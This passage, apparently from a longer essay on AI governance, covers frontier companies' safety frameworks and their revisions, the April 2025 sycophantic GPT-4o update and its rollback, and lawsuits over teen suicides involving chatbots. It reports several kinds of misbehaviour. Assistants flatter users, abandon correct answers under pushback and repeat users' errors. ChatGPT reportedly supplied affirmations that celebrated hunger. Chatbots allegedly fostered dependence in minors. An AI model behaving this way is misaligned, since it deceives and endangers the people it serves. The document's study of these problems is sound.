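| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act becomes law | The state |

At the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level they had defined as intolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, so the promise can't explain theirs, although Google DeepMind published only four days earlier and presumably knew about the promise in advance. The British government had also asked leading companies for their safety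 policies before its own summit in November 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its framework a month after that summit.

The Seoul commitments probably led to many of the later frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that have published one, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and nine did so after Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments and have no published framework. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is weak evidence, though, because companies that were willing to write a framework were also more willing to sign. Six signatories, including the French developer Mistral, promised to publish a framework but have not.

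The idea came from people who could be counted as either insiders or outsiders. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, with helping to develop its policy. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI. Unlike the campaigners against Google or Amazon, they influenced Anthropic by supplying a method it could use. The companies also borrowed from one another. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta with informing its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

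The public warnings probably didn't create the concern at Anthropic or OpenAI, though they may have helped it reach other companies. In 2023 the warnings made it easier for governments to ask companies for promises, and the governments then spread a practice that a few companies had started.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion got 0 per cent if the company did not mention it and 100 per cent if the commitment could hardly be improved. The criteria covered finding risks, measuring them, reducing them and deciding who is responsible, and each area had equal weight.

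Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. This suggests many companies could promise more without inventing new provisions, at least in areas such as audits and risk committees, where other industries have long experience.

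The frameworks did best on procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. They did much worse on measures that would let outsiders check the decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Seven companies made no provision for internal audits of AI risk, and no company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, partly because nobody yet knows how to build reliable ones.

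These scores should be treated with some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, not behaviour, so a careful company with a short framework could score badly. They describe their benchmark as aspirational, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop what aviation developed over decades. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Rankings depend on what the assessor counts. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also considered research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

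In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They classified each clause by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action, and compared OpenAI's list of dangers with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk from the research literature. OpenAI commits to testing systematically for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework allows but does not request tests for most of the other risks, including users' overreliance on a chatbot.

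Their most important finding is that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can make decisions without it. The group consists of senior staff who review test results and recommend safeguards. The framework makes the board's Safety and Security Committee responsible for overseeing the decisions of the chief executive or his delegate. California's conditions have protected that committee since October 2025, so the chief executive's discretion is now more firmly limited than it would be under the framework alone.

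Other conclusions in the analysis are less persuasive. Coggins and colleagues write that the framework demands nothing because it is only a PDF file, but by that standard no company policy could demand anything. They also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm, because it removed that label from the framework. OpenAI said the label had not played an operational role. Removing it takes away a warning, but that isn't the same as encouraging the release of such models.

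### Grades, and whether companies respond to them

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, now grades AI companies on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included system cards, research papers, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded each area from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the results, and the table compares them with those in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025).

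| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) | +0.25 |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) | +0.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− (0.87) | – |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | +0.10 |
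| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | – |

No company earned more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, and six of the nine failed it. Most overall scores rose slightly over the year, but small differences mean little because the institute changed some of the indicators. In 2026, for example, it began to count military use and the handling of serious incidents.

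The reviewers are well-known experts but not a neutral sample. Russell signed the pause letter, and another reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the extinction-risk statement. A third, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group whose lawyer OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to download. It argues that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and these objections don't explain why.

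It is hard to find a practice that a company changed because of a bad grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered it, whereas almost none had shown interest at first. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so taking part is the easiest way to raise a grade. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

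Meta is the company most likely to have responded to the rankings. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework. However, the institute notes that Meta and four other companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and those deadlines would explain the timing at least as well.

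The *Gender Shades* audit gave Microsoft a single error rate that its engineers could reduce and the same researchers could measure again. An overall grade of D is much harder to act on. Stelling and colleagues tried to solve this by attaching a suggested improvement to every score. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the scoring, and Stelling and colleagues found changes for the worse in both. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it might give outside testers information. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, a month after it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as doubling the speed of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and it replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating".

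### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI revised its safety framework on 15 April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for example in elections. Instead, it would address this risk through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for misuse after release.

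OpenAI's earlier framework had four risk levels and barred the release of any model rated above "medium". Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, so the old rules would have barred a model one level higher. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about this pattern of companies demoting a risk just as their systems get close to it. Oren Etzioni, who had founded an organisation to detect AI fakes, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI.

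One AI safety researcher defended OpenAI but asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him because his employer had not authorised him to speak. He said persuasion is hard to measure before a release and its danger is vaguer than that of a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit, because a model that writes a convincing essay may do harm or good depending on who uses it, and nobody can reproduce an election in a laboratory to test its effect. But difficulty alone is not a good reason to stop testing. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own.

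The new version also permitted the release of "high" risk models with adequate safeguards, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because it no longer required tests of models it had adapted for particular uses. But he was glad that it had voluntarily updated the document. Other specialists praised the document's clearer categories and its new focus on models that evade safeguards or copy themselves.

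### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards were adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now says it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of a catastrophe was also significant. In place of the old commitment, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

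Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stops while the others continue, it argued, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, since protecting a model from the best state hackers would probably require government help. Tests had been less decisive than Anthropic had hoped, often showing that a model might be dangerous but not that it was, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had also not introduced the strict rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage.

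The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its decision. Stelling and colleagues describe how this weakening can spread when companies measure their own risk against that of their competitors, because each company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the others. Anthropic's decision is also hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't contain.

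The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, has argued that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore them. This is a real problem. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise first. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize most revisions, credit Anthropic with explaining this revision at length in public.

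The old pledge was also less absolute than its reputation suggested. In the previous version, Anthropic had written that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The February revision made this exception the rule. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking skills, so it was still willing to hold a model back from the public even with no pledge to pause in force. But it had given up a commitment that employees and critics could quote, as Google's staff had quoted the 2018 list of forbidden applications.

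Competition is the most plausible cause of the change, since Anthropic itself gives that reason. The Pentagon's ultimatum in the same week is a less plausible cause, because it concerned military use and a policy this long would have taken months to write.

### What the laws added

Legislators built on what the companies were already doing. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an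 unreasonable risk of severe harm. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 made the commitments in AI companies' frameworks enforceable. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results, no regulator could penalise it. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation when so many commitments begin with "may".

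But California largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law allows a company to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Fining companies for breaking their promises may give them a reason to promise less.

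The European rules go further because they also address what a framework must contain. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing the code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that covers specified risks. Persuasion is the clearest example. In April 2025, members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version, three months later, listed harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its own framework in April, signed the code, and by August it had a duty in Europe to assess the closely related risk of harmful manipulation.

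Outsiders cannot easily tell how well OpenAI carries out that duty, because the detailed reports go to the AI Office, not the public. Signing is also optional. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether they hold up in a dispute with a large company.

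The toughest official action of 2026 came under rules meant to control exports, not under any of these laws. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, and it later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. Officials can act quickly under such rules, but developers cannot know in advance what they must do to comply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would formalize this power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

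The White House has also moved towards outside checks. According to Hashim and colleagues, its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The value of these audits will depend heavily on what the auditors examine. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews. Such a review can find a test that staff skipped or a report that never reached the board, and research in other industries suggests that people work more carefully when they expect one. But a company could pass a compliance review by following a very weak framework.

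To go further, an auditor would need more than the published documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says. At the next level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods to do that. The company also usually pays its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop it from shopping around for a lenient one.

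## Flattering chatbots: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, nine days after revising its safety framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, a fault that the framework did not commit OpenAI to testing for. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They had been measuring it for more than two years, but OpenAI added it to its launch tests only after users complained.

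### What researchers had found by 2023

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. People compare two answers and pick the one they think is better, and a second program, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. Companies then train the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, warned that such training could reward answers that only look good.

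In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from invented users who first described their own views, and the models tended to pick the answer the user would favour. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) extended this to arithmetic. All but the smallest model rejected a wrong sum nearly every time when asked about it neutrally, but the models tended to endorse it when the user did.

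Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more realistic conversations:

1. *Feedback.* The assistants praised an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
2. *Challenges.* After a correct answer, the researchers replied that they didn't think it was right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions.
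3. *Suggested answers.* When the user tentatively proposed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. GPT-4 was the most robust of the five.
4. *Copied mistakes.* When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic used for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs better, and fitted a model of people's choices:

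$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on how the two answers compare on feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight people gave to that feature, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

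The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower in 45 per cent of cases. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Human feedback seemed to be one of several causes of flattery.

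### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote, and some of the examples were more serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites one from Bloomberg, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

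By Sunday, Altman had conceded on X that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised better training, more testing by users before release and a choice of personalities. One user on the company's forum called the flattery manipulation and complained that there was no accountability (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the post "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem (Willison, 2025, *30th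 April 2025*).

The fuller account came on 2 May, and Willison's next post, *2nd May 2025*, welcomed it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which rate whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and so on. In the simplest version, the total reward for an answer would be a weighted sum:

$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$

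Each $r$ is one rating and each $w$ is its weight. The April update added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

This explanation is plausible because the model has just flattered the person who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT, whereas the crowd-workers who judged responses to misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues did not hold the mistaken beliefs. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested it directly.

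Later research on other companies' models suggests that feedback is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models. Even before any training as assistants, the models deferred to claims in a prompt, but they seldom abandoned an answer when a user objected. Every version trained as an assistant gave way to such objections, which suggests that the later training is responsible, though not necessarily human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers developers use in an earlier training step. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where the user deserved agreement. A company that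 stopped using feedback would therefore lose useful information and might still have a sycophantic model.

### The warning OpenAI overrode

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

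None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered malicious users. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The gap between the Model Spec and the tests looks like decoupling, though apparently nobody intended it.

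Public complaints very probably caused the rollback. OpenAI's other evidence had favoured the update, no law required a change, and the reversal began three days after the rollout was complete. The company says it was also watching internal signals that weekend, so it might have acted without the publicity, but perhaps more slowly. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the complaints made it a high enough priority for OpenAI to change its launch process.

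In its second account OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to the judgement of its testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. Outsiders were starting to describe the danger in the same way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published that July, responded to a newspaper article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling".

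### Checking the promises

The first promise led to a published result within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 7 August, reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better, based on fixed messages resembling real conversations. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less often among paying ones.

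OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, so the improvement wasn't just a recovery from April's mistake. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the training and the test used similar grading, the model could have learned to avoid what the grader scores as flattery while still flattering users in subtler ways.

An outsider could not repeat the test from the card because its section on sycophancy includes neither the messages nor the grading instructions. Independent researchers have built their own tests. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines whether 106 models become more agreeable when a request ends with a question like the one in its title. Such tests can rank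 models, but they use different prompts and definitions, so they can't confirm that flattery in ChatGPT fell by 69 per cent.

OpenAI then reported more on emotional reliance than on sycophancy. In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, it introduced launch tests for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and for signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) discuss these tests but not sycophancy. Sycophancy is also missing from the baseline safety tests in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and from the safety, health and hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, but without regularly published scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

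The newer tests, used since early 2026, are more demanding in that a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies. OpenAI then counts the share of replies that comply with its policies. On emotional reliance, it reported 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement over the previous model in tests designed for users under 18. However, a chatbot can overpraise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it, so good scores on emotional reliance do not rule out flattery.

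It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block launches. Both GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse on OpenAI's fixed test of emotional reliance than the versions they replaced, and OpenAI released them anyway. It disclosed the decline, as it had promised, and tests with real users showed an improvement for one of the two models. OpenAI had also promised to consider behaviour problems, but not to stop a launch for every small decline. The best evidence that it will delay a launch over behaviour is its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, though flattery was not the stated reason.

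### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Others resented not having a choice, which Lai considers a main reason individual complaints became a collective protest, although the data can show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence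 of what ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users thought.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts that its researchers could classify. About 15 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, and nearly 10 per cent concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Others discussed practical matters such as notice periods and replacements. In the Japanese and English comments covered by *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), some people grieved for GPT-4o as a lost friend, while others thought GPT-5 reasoned badly.

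The model these users wanted back was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, by OpenAI's own measure. But GPT-4o may also have been warmer or better at creative writing, and a user could want those qualities without wanting false praise. On 15 August OpenAI tried to make GPT-5 friendlier without making it more flattering, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It later reported that the 15 August version did worse on emotional reliance than the October version. It is unclear whether the added warmth was responsible, because OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for the original GPT-5.

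OpenAI had listened to users throughout. Thumbs-up ratings, the A/B test results, the complaints in April and the protest in August were all forms of public opinion, but they supported different decisions. They conflicted partly because what people like at the time can differ from what they would want on reflection. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* notes, Cheng and colleagues found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. The people most harmed by such advice may also be the least likely to complain about it.

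Letting each user choose a model would settle a disagreement about style. It works less well for safety, because someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot is likely to choose it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw users' attachment to the model as a safety concern in itself, since a model that is very good at responding to emotions can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. But a company could use that argument to dismiss any customer who objects to losing a product. The business owner whose workflow was disrupted had an ordinary complaint, and so did people who had paid for a choice of models. Abruptly removing a companion can also hurt someone who already depends on it.

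OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite another round of protests. By then, families were suing the company over the deaths of people who had confided in the model. OpenAI said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that meant hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had given only weeks of notice. A longer notice period would have given businesses more time to adapt, and people who relied on GPT-4o for companionship more time to find other support, without requiring OpenAI to keep the model indefinitely.

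## Self-harm and minors: families, regulators and chatbot makers

In October 2024, before families began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, a mother in Florida named Megan Garcia brought a similar case against a smaller company, Character Technologies. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends or partners. Garcia alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into sexual conversations and emotional dependence, and that the app had no adequate safeguards for a child who talked about suicide.

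*Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps* (Duffy, 2025) credits the suit with drawing public attention to companion apps, which let users design a chatbot's personality, often with weaker limits on what it may say than ChatGPT has. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, so Garcia could argue that Character.AI was a defective product. The ruling also gave Garcia some power over the company, because a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal documents.

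### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI announced new protections on the day Garcia sued, including pop-ups that pointed users to a crisis line. It can't have built these in a day, so it had probably started work on them after the death or after journalists began asking about it. In December 2024 two Texas families also sued, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. The following March it began sending parents reports on how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to, but not on what they said.

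On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went much further, announcing that from 25 November nobody under 18 could hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company itself said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. It also said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, which made the ban easier to adopt. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

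The table pairs the main pressures with the steps that followed them. It shows only the order of events.

| Date | Pressure | Company step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Crisis-line pop-ups the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Teen model within days; reports for parents in March 2025 |
| April 2025 | *Wall Street Journal* reports that Meta's chatbots engage in sexual role-play with minors | Meta calls the findings "manufactured" but restricts such chats |
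| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls the same day |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven companies | OpenAI publishes its age-prediction plan on 16 September |
| 16 September 2025 | Parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls on 29 September |
| 13 October 2025 | California's companion-chatbot law signed | Character.AI announces its ban on 29 October |
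| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Age prediction begins on 20 January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Garcia's and other families' suits are pending | Character.AI and Google agree to settle |
| February 2026 | Lawyers tell a California court that they will file more suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens launches on 18 August |

The California law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243 because he thought it could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Two weeks after that, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal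 proposed banning minors from using AI companions. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

### What OpenAI had already planned

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. His parents, Matthew and Maria, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him harmful information. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody at the company intervened.

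OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. But a week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the work as "already underway" and said the company had begun building tools for families earlier that year.

Part of this is well supported. On 4 August, 22 days before the suit, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced reminders to take a break and said the company was developing ways to detect distress. It also said OpenAI had worked with more than 90 physicians and was setting up an advisory group on mental health and young people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) adds that the original card, from early August, had already mentioned work on better tests for conversations about distress.

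The 4 August announcement did not mention parental controls or age prediction, so the only support for OpenAI's account of those is its own statement. The account is believable because a month is a short time to build linked accounts and an alert system with trained reviewers. The suit did affect what OpenAI told the public and when. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had meant to wait for its next major update before saying more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind. Earlier outside pressure, including Garcia's case and the April complaints about flattery, may also have influenced work that predates the Raine suit.

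Within three weeks, OpenAI changed its policy on contacting the authorities. On 26 August it said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. On 16 September Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Later that day Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had ordered OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and four other companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. The order required the companies to answer but did not accuse them of breaking the law.

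The attorneys general of California and Delaware may have influenced OpenAI as much as the senators did. They wrote to the company about young users' safety on 5 September, while they were deciding whether to let it restructure, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to satisfy them. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits both offices with helping to shape its approach.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to predict users' ages, independent of any family's lawsuit. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reports that age prediction was also meant to let the company offer an "adult mode". To sell erotic conversation to adults, OpenAI has to know which users are adults.

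### From misuse to age-appropriate design

Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. This approach treats the danger mainly as requests the model should recognise and refuse. In early August 2025, OpenAI still described GPT-4o's failures to notice delusion or emotional dependence as rare.

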